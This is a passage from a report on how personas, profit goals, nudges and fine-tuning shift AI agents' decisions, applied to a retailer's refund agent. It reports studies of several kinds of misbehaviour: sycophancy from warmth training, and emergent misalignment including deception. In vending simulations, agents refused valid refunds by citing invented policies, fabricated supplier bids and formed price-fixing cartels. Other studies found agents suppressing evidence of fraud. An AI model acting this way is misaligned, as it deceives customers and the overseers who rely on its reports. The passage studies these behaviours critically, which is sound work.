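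Both kinds of prompt changed what the agents chose. For example, they picked organic milk when Sarah valued the welfare of people and nature, and family-owned businesses when she valued tradition. Agents with the same value or preference also took more similar sequences of steps than agents with different ones. Agents tended to go straight to the matching filter when given a concrete preference. When given an abstract value, they first wrote out what it might mean on that page, which gave them more chances to go wrong. One agent planned to look for a long-established café for Sarah, but then filtered for more than four stars and took the first result.

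Discount badges and bestseller labels often won out over the stated value. Agents shopping for headphones on behalf of a frugal Sarah consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less, and explained the choice as frugal. GPT-4o took 5.9 steps on average to complete a task with a stated value when the page had no promotions, and 2.6 when it did. (The badges appeared on only six of the tasks, so differences between the tasks may account for some of that gap.)

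A refund agent sees order records with labels such as "premium customer" or "previous complaint", rather than discount badges. If the prompt asks it to be fair, it might base its decision on one of those labels and then describe the result as fair. To detect this, the retailer would have to rerun a set of old requests without the label and check whether the decisions changed, because reading the replies wouldn't be enough.

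### Expert personas and accuracy

Many prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert, for example "You are a senior claims adjuster with 20 years of experience." The evidence that this makes its decisions more accurate is poor. Licato and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which personas did no better than chance at improving answers to a set of exam questions, and another from that year in which role-play made reasoning worse on some tests. *Consistent but Biased* cites a more recent test with GPT-5, in which specialist role prompts changed the language of a simulated tumour board but not its decisions. Besta and colleagues also found that personas hardly affected scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

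None of these studies concerned refunds or claims, and the 2024 results come from models that companies have mostly replaced. The findings probably still apply, because telling a model that it has 20 years of experience gives it no information about the retailer's policy, products or past disputes. An expert role could still make an agent more likely to decide one way without making it more accurate. For example, an agent told that it is a fraud investigator may flag more claims as fraudulent, including honest ones.

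### Words that single out an action

Two conditions would explain most of these results. A description affects decisions more when it points to a particular action the agent can take, and also when the task leaves the choice open.

The best evidence that action words matter is an experiment in which Wang and colleagues rewrote a persona. The original "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", which points directly to talking, one of the four actions in the games. The rewritten version kept the sociable character but replaced the plain words with phrases such as "collaborative epistemic exchange". The correlation between the persona's effects in different games then fell from 0.22 to 0.01. For another persona, which promised to examine every source once, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.37.

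The paper describes the first of these as a 95 percent drop, which is correct but makes a modest correlation sound larger than it was. The rewritten persona was obscure as well as abstract, so some of the drop may come from jargon that the model could make little use of. A fairer test would replace "prefers conversation" with a plain adjective such as "sociable".

Other results are consistent with this, however. The chair agents in *Consistent but Biased* brought in the patient's family mainly when their persona included rules of conduct. Foster and Rawski's profit-maximising prompt, which gave the model an identity but didn't specify how much weight to give each consideration, shifted its decisions only part of the way towards maximising profit. In the web experiment, the persona trait "vegan" led the agent directly to a filter, whereas "tradition" didn't.

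Adding verbs to a persona is not enough to change what an agent decides. Wang and colleagues counted the action words in each persona and found that the count didn't reliably predict whether the persona's effects would carry over to another game. The persona about examining everything had four such words, but they covered every available action and so favoured none. Licato and colleagues found that personas that described what to do predicted success in the board game no better than personas that described how to be. An instruction to collect football merchandise names an action, but not one that a player can take in a war game. For the refund agent, "asks for a receipt before paying" singles out an available action, unlike "takes every case seriously".

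The other condition is that the agent has an open choice. This follows Besta and colleagues' suggestion that personas matter little where a task leaves no room for judgement. It also explains why adjectives alone sometimes have large effects. "Uncooperative" names no action, but when an agent's only real decision is whether to accept an offer, the obvious way to be uncooperative is to reject it.

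One result, from Han and colleagues' sycophancy test, doesn't fit this explanation. An agreeable persona should have made the models give way more often, because "agreeable" is very close in meaning to "agrees with the user" and the test's moral dilemmas had no correct answer, but it didn't. Perhaps the models stuck to their answers because they had already given them. The explanation also needs a test of its own, because patterns are easy to find in finished experiments and these ones used different models, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

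### A test with refund requests

No published experiment has varied a persona while keeping the rules the same in routine business decisions that have a known right answer. The retailer could run one by expanding the trial of 50 unusual requests suggested earlier to 400 old requests. The policy should settle half of them and leave the other half open, like the kettle in the crushed box. Three experienced clerks would independently decide the open requests, and their majority answer would serve as the reference. The agent would then decide all 400 requests under several prompts, each containing the same refund policy.

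| Addition to the prompt | Example | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | The model's own leaning |
| Trait | "You are generous and trusting." | Whether an adjective changes payments |
| Rule | "If the evidence is balanced, pay." | Whether an instruction does so without a character |
| Trait and rule | Both sentences | Whether the character adds anything to the rule |
| Irrelevant manner | "You talk like a weary cowboy." | How much any extra text changes payments |

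The trait and the rule each need a strict version as well, which makes eight prompts. The retailer should test each prompt with the agent described as part of the customer-care team and again as part of the fraud team, to compare the effect of the persona with that of the team description. With five runs per request to average out chance, the test requires 32,000 decisions, about as many as the agent makes in three months. Nobody receives any money, so the cost is mainly computing time and the clerks' work on 200 cases.

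The payments would show whether the persona changed the agent's decisions, however its replies sounded. If "generous and trusting" brought the agent's decisions on open cases closer to the clerks' without changing those on settled cases, that would be the first good evidence for designing a refund agent's personality. If it also led the agent to pay claims that the policy plainly excludes, the persona would have introduced a bias. If the rule worked equally well with and without the trait, the retailer could keep the persona for the replies and leave it out of the decisions. The retailer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed its model, since the adjectives that cut GPT-4o's research score by two thirds had no such effect on Claude.

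## Does a persona make repeated decisions consistent?

A persona that changes an agent's decisions might be worth having if it made them more consistent, so that the agent didn't pay for one crushed box on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday. In the best experiment on this question, two strong personas did make repeated decisions agree far more often, as many managers would expect, but mainly because they pushed almost every case towards the same answer.

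### The same evidence under four chairs

The experiment comes from *Consistent but Biased*, the source of the earlier comparison between rules and traits. It simulated a spine surgery department with seven AI agents. They discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a condition in which wear in the neck squeezes the spinal cord. Five of the agents, including a radiologist and a neurologist, reported on each case and its risks. The researchers generated these reports once and reused them word for word in every run. A deputy and a rehabilitation physician then argued over the options, and the chair decided. The chair's main options were to operate now, order more tests first, or treat the patient without surgery.

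Only the prompts for the chair and its deputy changed. The chair either had no persona or was consultative, autocratic or avoidant. With personas written as rules of conduct, each chair decided each case three times, which made 240 runs. Another 120 runs used personas written as traits. The table gives the results for the personas written as rules.

| Chair | Chose to operate now | All three runs agreed | Agreement expected by luck | Fleiss κ |
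|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 50% | 25% | 0.31 |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% | 0.20 |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% | 0.31 |

Some clinical systems treat agreement between runs as a sign of reliability. A hospital that did so here would pick the avoidant chair, which gave the same ruling every time in 18 of 20 cases, and its department would then almost never operate immediately.

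### How much agreement luck produces

If the refund agent approves 90 percent of requests at random, three runs on the same request will all approve it with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and all refuse it with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. The three decisions therefore match 73 percent of the time, even though they don't depend on what the request says. In general, if the shares of the two answers are *p* and *q*, three random runs agree with probability *p*³ + *q*³. For an agent that approves half of all requests, this is only 25 percent.

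By the same calculation, most of the autocratic chair's consistency comes from how often it chose to operate. It did so in 93 percent of runs, so its three rulings would match by chance in 81 percent of cases, and they actually matched in 85 percent. The rulings of the chair without a persona matched much less often, but the rate was 25 percentage points above chance.

Fleiss κ (kappa) expresses this comparison as one number. It is the agreement between pairs of runs minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible gain over chance. A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Without a persona, two runs of the same case agreed 65 percent of the time, against 49.5 percent expected by chance, so κ is (0.65 − 0.495)/(1 − 0.495), or 0.31. With the autocratic chair persona, two runs agreed 90 percent of the time, but the agreement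 expected by chance was 87.6 percent, so κ is 0.20.

With only 20 cases, these scores are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for the chair without a persona runs from 0.02 to 0.58. When that chair's score is subtracted from the autocratic chair's, the interval for the difference runs from −0.54 to 0.34. The researchers added this analysis after fixing their plan. The experiment therefore can't rule out that a persona makes decisions somewhat more or less consistent, but it does show that a rise in raw agreement from 50 to 90 percent is not evidence of greater consistency.

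### Less noise, more bias

The personas seem to have shifted the chair's threshold for operating while mostly keeping the cases in the same order. The autocratic chair was inconsistent on only three cases, the same three in which the chair without a persona never operated.

A refund agent could behave the same way. Suppose its impression of a claim's strength, on a scale from 0 to 100, varies by up to 10 points either way between runs, and it pays when the impression is above 50. It will sometimes pay and sometimes refuse the same claim with a strength of about 55. If a generous persona lowers the bar to 20, the agent pays that claim every time and is inconsistent only on claims between 10 and 30. Few customers send claims that weak, so the agent looks very consistent. But it also now pays every claim at 35, which it used to refuse.

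One of the medical cases shows that consistent decisions can still overlook an important diagnosis. A 75-year-old man's walking had been getting worse for two years. Scans showed pressure on the spinal cord in his neck, but he also had signs of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain that can affect walking. Given the same evidence three times, the chair without a persona chose surgery once, treatment without surgery once and more tests once. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation all three times and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. The man's real doctors also performed that operation, but his walking kept getting worse, and they later put in a shunt to drain the fluid.

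That outcome doesn't prove the operation was wrong, but three different rulings would have shown a supervisor that the case was doubtful. A retailer can find doubtful cases by running each open request three times and sending those with split rulings to a clerk, but this check wouldn't work with a persona that forces the rulings to agree.

*Consistent but Biased* takes its terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, which holds that a fixed policy removes scatter but carries its own bias into every decision. In the experiment, "bias" means only a shift away from the decisions of the chair without a persona, because the cases have no agreed right answers and the published treatment was one team's choice. The autocratic chair may therefore have been right more often than the neutral one. Likewise, if the refund agent refuses too many valid claims by default, a generous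 persona could reduce both bias and noise. The retailer can find out whether it does only by comparing the agent's decisions with a reference.

Personas written as traits gave less consistency for the bias they introduced than personas written as rules. The autocratic and avoidant personas written as traits kept 57 and 76 percent of the effect that the rules had on operating now, but a smaller share of the gain in agreement between runs. Without a persona, the first two runs differed in 40 percent of cases. Avoidant rules cut this to 5 percent, while avoidant traits cut it only to 35 percent, when chance alone would have given about 30 percent, though the 35 percent is only seven cases.

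The design has other limits. The case summaries were short, came without images and may have been in the models' training data. The deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's, so the effects can't be attributed to either prompt alone. When the test was repeated with a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and again with reworded rules, the autocratic and avoidant personas pushed decisions in the same directions as before. These repeats confirm the bias, but they covered only ten cases with one run each, so they can't show whether agreement changed. The personas mostly affected when surgery would happen and seem to have had little effect on whether it would. Under every set of rules, the chair intended surgery in at least 88 percent of rulings.

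### Steady averages, unsteady reasons

An agent's average decision can stay the same across repeated runs even if its persona is linked to its decisions in some runs and not in others. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) built 181 virtual chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies. They scored each real executive's public statements on five moral concerns (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and wrote the scores into a persona prompt. The virtual executives answered a questionnaire about the same concerns and judged six dilemmas about killing one person to save several. The researchers ran everything five times.

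The agents' average answers hardly changed between rounds. But when the prompt told the agents to use one concern at a time, only concern for authority predicted their judgements in the same direction in all five rounds. Agents that cared more about harm accepted the sacrifice more readily in one round, and less readily or no differently in the others.

The researchers consider a second prompt, which let the agents use all five scores together, more stable because loyalty kept the same direction in all five rounds. This is weak evidence. Under this prompt, the five concerns together explained at most 1.5 percent of the variation in judgements, and authority, which had been positive in every round under the first prompt, was negative in four out of five. If the concerns had no connection to the judgements, each would still keep the same sign through five independent rounds one time in 16,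 and at least one of the five would do so about 28 percent of the time.

The executives' results suggest that a steady approval rate would not show that personas are working as designed. If a retailer gave its agents in different countries different personas, the overall share of refund requests they approved could stay the same every month even if the personas had no lasting connection with who got a refund.

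### Temperature, and why zero isn't enough

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, is a more direct way to reduce noise. Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, varied both temperature and persona. They had pairs of agents label 579 passages from online maths lessons with eight codes, such as "greeting" or "time management". The agents were given bold, empathetic or balanced personas and ran on six open models.

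Raising the temperature made the two agents less likely to agree at the first attempt in all six models, and giving them different personas did so in four. Neither change reliably brought the labels closer to those of human coders. Letting the agents discuss their disagreements didn't help either. Of the 70 comparisons with a statistically significant difference, a single agent did better than the pair in 65.

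These results also show why accuracy needs to be corrected for chance, just as agreement does. The best model matched the human coders on 90 percent of labels. But each code applied to only about 7.6 percent of the passages on average, so a program that always answered "no" would have matched the humans about 92 percent of the time.

The experiment used small models and compared two agents with each other, whereas a retailer cares more about whether one agent makes the same decision each time. Still, temperature had a more dependable effect than the persona, and changing it doesn't push decisions towards a particular answer, as a persona can.

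Lowering the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the noise. Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency even at that setting. One reason is that computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server may group requests differently from a quiet one, which changes the order. When two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. Many newer models that reason before they answer don't let the company set the temperature.

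Another option is to run the agent several times on each request and take the majority decision. If the agent is wrong in one run out of ten on every request, and its errors are independent from run to run, taking the majority of three runs cuts the error rate to 2.8 percent. This takes three times as much computation and does not correct bias. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim in every run, the majority decision will also be to refuse it.

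### Defaults and suggestions

The screen or form in which an agent records its decision can also change what it decides. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) adapted a game that psychologists had used with people. The player chooses among baskets that hold hidden numbers of prizes and pays two points to reveal each number. In half the games, one basket is the default, which the player can accept straight away.

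When offered a default, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku all earned an estimated 179.54 points on average. The identical scores suggest that all four took the default every time. They beat the human players, who earned about 175, because the default was usually a good basket. Without a default, GPT-4o Mini paid to reveal far too much information and earned 143 points, fewer than the 150 it would have earned by picking at random. So a default can make good and bad decision-makers look equally consistent and skilled.

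*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026) extended the test to 14 models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* that people accepted the default about 88 percent of the time and several models 99 to 100 percent. When the game made it cheaper to look at unhelpful information, people used that information 57 percent of the time and most models 83 to 100 percent. Models that reasoned at length resisted better, but the researchers estimated that they could cost 30 to 100 times as much to run. Choosing from a grid of hidden prizes is very different from handling refunds, so the exact percentages won't carry over. The direction of the effects probably will, since the discount badges and menu positions described earlier had similar effects in tasks closer to business.

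Security filters won't solve this. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) points out that defaults are an ordinary part of interface design and contain no hidden hostile instruction for a filter to detect. If the retailer's refund form opens with "refuse" preselected, the agent may refuse more often, whatever its persona. The retailer can check by running the same requests with "refuse" preselected, with "approve" preselected and with neither.

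### The same choice in other words

Describing a task differently can change a model's decisions more than giving it a persona does. In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), models divided money between themselves and another party. Most proposed a nearly even split. They kept more for themselves when the researchers presented the same choice as a currency exchange, and persona prompts had less effect than this change. Investment Executive reports that the paper calls the models' fairness "fragile", and that in more complex tasks their preferences were less stable and depended more on chance.

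A refund agent might therefore decide differently if its payment tool is named "adjust account balance" instead of "refund customer". Someone editing the persona prompt probably wouldn't think to check the tool's name.

Customers also word the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness to wording by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, but their score is a ratio of two accuracies, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If new wording turns ten right decisions into wrong ones and ten wrong decisions into right ones, accuracy stays the same and the agent gets a perfect score, even though 20 customers got a different answer because of their phrasing. A retailer should also count how many decisions change.

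A persona's wording may matter even when its meaning stays the same. When *Consistent but Biased* reworded the consultative chair's rules, the chair's share of rulings to operate now fell from 60 to 30 percent on the same ten cases. The new wording was run only once per case, so the drop could be chance, but it is a good reason to test seemingly harmless edits before they go live.

### Long conversations and new versions of the model

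*Humanizing LLMs* found that a persona can also weaken over a long conversation. One plausible cause is that the persona prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the model processes. This finding is about personality, so it doesn't show that decisions drift too. Anthropic's shop agent soon broke its promise to drop discount codes, which suggests that decisions can drift, although its customers' persistence may fully explain the reversal.

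The retailer can test for drift by making the same refund request at the start of a conversation and again after 20 messages about delivery times. It can also avoid most of the problem by starting a new session for each request, or by using code to decide from a completed form. Drift would then mainly affect the tone of the replies.

Changes to the model are harder to avoid, because the supplier makes them. *Consistent but Biased* replaced the model that ran the chair and its deputy. With the same persona, the autocratic chair then ruled to operate now 80 percent of the time on the ten cases, down from 97 percent. That drop is small compared with the persona's effect, and part of it may be chance. Other model changes have mattered much more, as the difference between GPT-4o and OpenAI's small reasoning models in the cooperation game showed.

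Rabanser and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests over time, since reliability can decline unnoticed as the systems around an agent change. A simple method for the retailer is to keep 1,000 old requests and run them through both versions of the model before switching. Random variation will change some decisions, but about as many in each direction. Suppose that rerunning the old version changes 60 decisions, 30 each way, while the new version changes 90, with 70 going from payment to refusal and 20 the other way. Chance would rarely produce such an imbalance. The new version would approve 50 fewer requests per 1,000, so 500 fewer customers would be paid each month.

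### Success on every attempt

Researchers increasingly report pass^k, which counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all *k* runs. The older measure, pass@k, requires only one success. If an agent is right with probability *p* in each independent run, pass^k is *p*ᵏ and pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Over five runs, an agent with a 90 percent chance of being right on every request scores 59 percent on pass^k and more than 99.99 percent on pass@k. An agent that is always right on 90 percent of requests and always wrong on the rest scores 90 percent on both. The two agents have the same average success rate, so the gap between the measures reflects inconsistency between runs that the average does not show.

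Real agents fall between these extremes. In the airline test of policy monitors described earlier, GPT-5.2 without a monitor succeeded in 63 percent of runs and completed 34 percent of tasks in all four runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only 16 percent of them all four times. Some of its failures were therefore random, while others were on tasks it usually got wrong.

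Each customer gets only one decision, so a score of 59 percent on the strict measure doesn't mean that 41 percent of customers receive a wrong one. The measure also doesn't distinguish an agent that is consistently wrong from one that fails once in every five runs, because both score zero.

Rabanser and colleagues also score whether an agent reaches its answer in the same way each time. They compare the mix of actions across runs and, separately, the order of those actions. Models usually chose similar actions but varied the order, which matters if the refund agent should confirm a customer's identity before reading out an address. Another score measures how much cost and running time vary. For refunds, the outcome score should be judged on its own, because the overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and costs. An agent that scores only 0.40 on outcomes can reach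 0.70 overall if it scores 0.85 on the other two.

### What a company's own test should report

The trial proposed earlier already runs each of the 400 old requests five times under each prompt, so the retailer can measure consistency from the same data. The invented results below show what the retailer should report for the open requests, using three runs instead of five to keep the arithmetic short. The clerks approved half of the open requests.

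| Measure | No persona | "You are generous and trusting" |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 50% | 90% |
| Decisions that are wrongful payments | 7.5% | 41% |
| Decisions that are wrongful refusals | 7.5% | 1% |
| All three runs agree | 70% | 76% |
| Agreement expected by luck | 25% | 73% |
| Fleiss κ | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| All three runs right | 65% | 49% |

The generous agent pays most of the invalid claims and barely distinguishes one request from another. Readers who saw only the fourth row would miss this and favour that agent.

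A low κ doesn't always indicate a fault, however. If 95 percent of requests deserve a refund, a good agent will approve nearly all of them, most of its agreement will be due to chance, and a few stray decisions will lower κ sharply. The score is also unstable when one answer dominates. *Consistent but Biased* recalculated the avoidant chair's κ on 10,000 random redraws of the cases, and in 1,233 of them κ was undefined because every ruling was the same. The table therefore needs the approval rate and the two kinds of error beside κ.

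The report should also state how many decisions change when the retailer rewords the request, alters the default, moves the request to the end of a long conversation or switches to a new version of the model. It should name the exact model, prompt and temperature. Pan and colleagues warn that comparisons between agents depend on the sample of tasks, their difficulty and who judges the results, so the retailer should say how it chose the requests and who set the right answers. It should also check those answers. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

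They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. A minimum is useful only if the test measures the score precisely enough. The confidence interval for κ was 0.56 wide with the 20 medical cases. It would shrink to roughly 0.13 with 400 requests, narrow enough to distinguish an agent that scores 0.6 from one that scores 0.8.

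## What else changes when a company alters an agent's traits or goals?

A retailer can rerun old refund requests under a new persona to see how the persona affects payments and refusals. Other changes are easier to miss. An agent trained to sound kinder may agree with a customer who is wrong about the return period, and an agent told to raise profits may invent a reason to refuse a valid claim.

### Why one change can bring others

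A language model learns from human text, where tone, character and conduct tend to go together. People who write gently, for example, often avoid contradicting their reader. Fine-tuning a model on gentle replies adjusts the same internal numbers that produce all its other replies, so training it to write gently can also make it more likely to agree.

A goal can have side effects without any such association. If an agent has to maximise profit, and refusing a refund saves 50 dollars, refusing serves the goal unless the agent's instructions rule it out. Better training examples might separate warmth from agreement, but they won't help much when the goal itself rewards the wrong act. In that case, the company has to change the goal or forbid the act.

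### Warmer models make more mistakes

The clearest evidence about manner comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, keeping the meaning and facts the same. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

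The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worse conditions rather than the average. The gap depended on what else the user's message contained.

| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
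|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A user with a false belief might ask for the capital of France and add that they think it is London. Agreeing with such a belief is a form of sycophancy, and the warm models did it about 40 percent more often than the original models.

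Warmth itself probably caused the increase in errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, the error rate rose by at most 3 points and in some conditions fell by as much as 13. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the increase. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but correcting for length reduced the increase only to 7.0 points. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold training replies may have differed in ways other than warmth.

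Most retailers control only the system prompt, so the more relevant test is the one where the researchers put their instructions for warmth there instead. The effects were smaller and less consistent across models. Still, when users stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another. Han and colleagues' agreeable persona had no such effect, but in their test the user disagreed after the model had answered, whereas here the user stated the belief along with the question. A persona may therefore affect a model's first answer more than it affects whether the model later changes that answer.

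For the refund agent, the risky message is one from a grieving customer who says she believes she has 60 days to return a kettle, when the policy gives her 30. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 monthly messages contain a false belief about the policy. If warmth added 11 percentage points to the error rate for these messages too, 55 more customers a month would get a wrong answer. Code that checks the delivery date would still stop a wrong payment, but the agent could tell the customer that she has another month.

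The real figure could be much lower, because the refund agent is given the policy, while the tested models had to answer from memory. All five models also date from 2024, and commercial developers may use better methods to make a model friendly. Even so, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality in 2025 because of concerns about sycophancy, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. This one case can't show that warmth caused the problem, but it does show that a supplier can change an agent's manner for every company that uses the model, including companies that never asked for the change.

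### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the task. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money and arguments for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that others have since produced it by fine-tuning on incorrect advice, and even on harmless material such as aesthetic preferences.

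A retailer might train a refund agent on old correspondence in which clerks used excuses to put off customers who had valid claims. Few retailers would train the agent on insecure code, but this correspondence is also a narrow set of bad examples.

To see how much the effect varies, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause it. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on subjects outside the training. They measured each change as a share of the room left for a model to get worse:

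Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here *r* is the share of bad answers before training and *r′* the share afterwards. If the share rises from 20 to 60 percent, Δ is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Model size made no clear difference. The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging, but Qwen's score may be low because the training method could adjust only part of its unusual design. The other, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception. If half its answers on that test were deceptive before training, about 71 percent would be deceptive afterwards. Deception also changed the most for nine of the 13 datasets.

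The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run might give a different ranking. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may simply be mistakes. The comparison between good and bad replies, which matters most to a retailer, is more reliable. Models trained on the same questions with good answers barely changed, so the quality of the replies matters far more than training itself. A retailer should remove misleading replies from its old correspondence before the agent trains on it.

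A company can get a similar effect without any training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of harmful financial or sports advice in a model's prompt and then asked it about other topics. When the prompt presented the examples as demonstrations, about a third of the scorable answers were misaligned. When it presented the same text as documents, about 1 percent were. Customer service prompts often include sample replies, which an agent will treat as demonstrations. Curt or evasive samples are much milder than harmful advice, so their effect may well be weaker, but they deserve the same scrutiny as the persona.

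Researchers disagree about why the effect occurs. One explanation is that training strengthens a bad character the model had already learned from human text. For example, an agent trained on evasive letters might take on the role of a clerk who doesn't care. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work that fits this explanation, which found similar patterns of internal activity linked to misalignment in separately trained models. Other explanations emphasise the intent implied by the training data, or properties of the training process. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in one model but found that internal changes earlier researchers had linked to it did not consistently accompany the bad behaviour.

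### A year of selling snacks for profit

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School tested a goal instead of a trait. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes their working paper, written with Andon Labs, the company that helped run Anthropic's shop. Twenty models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, each ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Each agent started with 500 dollars and a few snacks and drinks, and had to find suppliers, set prices, and deal with complaints and refunds. Its instructions were to maximise profit, and neither suggested nor forbade misconduct.

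The misconduct that followed included agents refusing refunds by claiming that a defect was normal product variation, and citing company policies that did not exist. In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email one another, and some of them fixed prices. Three agents formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member caught another undercutting the agreed price.

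The agents also paid for their own computing, on top of a $2 daily fee, so every minute spent on a complaint reduced profit. Their reasoning logs show that they first weighed refund requests carefully but later dismissed most of them, often without reading them through. Few retailers would charge an agent for computing, but many want to keep that cost down. An instruction to settle each case in as few steps as possible could have the same result, since refusing is usually the shortest way to close a doubtful claim.

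Soltes says the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents chose it to raise profit. The logs support this, as far as such logs can be trusted. But the Gazette gives no rates for individual models and mentions no comparison with agents that had a different goal or an added rule against misconduct. Some of the refusals might have happened under any instructions. Claudius also had to make a profit, but it mostly erred by giving things away, perhaps because its customers were real people.

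The problem persists in newer models. In a later run by Andon Labs, three agents competed to make the most money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That doesn't prove the misconduct increased its earnings, but a manager who looked only at profits would have picked this agent.

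The agents in that run could email management about problems, but every email got the same automatic reply saying that management "may or may not" act on it. A refund agent is in much the same position if its escalated cases go unread for a week.

Tests outside the vending business support the same conclusion. In *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026), agents built on 16 models were tasked with maximising a company's profit. When they came across evidence of fraud and violent crime, they suppressed it in most cases. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without any human help. How far above depended a good deal on innocuous-looking phrases in the prompt, which a company might write without ever noticing, and concern about starting a price war was part of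 the reason.

### Vague goals and the people who set them

The person who writes the instructions can also behave differently. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people tasks in which they could earn more by cheating, and let some of them hand the task to a machine. The research included 13 studies and more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. When people did the task themselves, 5 percent cheated. When they could set the machine a vague goal such as maximising profit, over 80 percent cheated to some extent, Zoe Rahwan says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*.

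A vague goal lets people benefit from cheating without having to ask for it. A manager who would never tell a clerk to refuse valid claims might readily tell an agent to "keep refund costs down" and not look closely at how it does so. The experiments tested goals and not personas, but a persona described as "tough on refunds" is just as vague. A rule of conduct is harder to use this way, because "refuse valid claims under 20 dollars" looks wrong as soon as someone writes it down.

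Köbis and colleagues found that machine agents were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A clerk who receives a shameful order may object, leak it or quietly ignore it, and a company that replaces clerks with an AI agent loses that check.

Stating a cost precisely can also encourage an agent to break rules. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as procurement chatbots that had to follow environmental regulations. The models often broke the rules when doing so was cheaper or when they were under social pressure. Naming the penalty could make this worse, because the models then treated a legal duty as a financial calculation. Suppose the law entitles a customer to a 50-dollar refund and the prompt mentions a 20-dollar penalty for withholding it. An agent that treats the penalty as a price will calculate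 that refusing saves 30 dollars. This is another reason to use stated weights only for cases that the policy and the law leave open.

### Testing for side effects and training them away

Supporters of designed personalities and goals can reply that every change to software has side effects, and a competent company tests for them and fixes what it finds. Some evidence supports this. Training on cold replies did little harm and sometimes improved accuracy. Some side effects of Lu and colleagues' training were improvements, and Foster and Rawski detected the harm from training for profit with a simple comparison against the original model.

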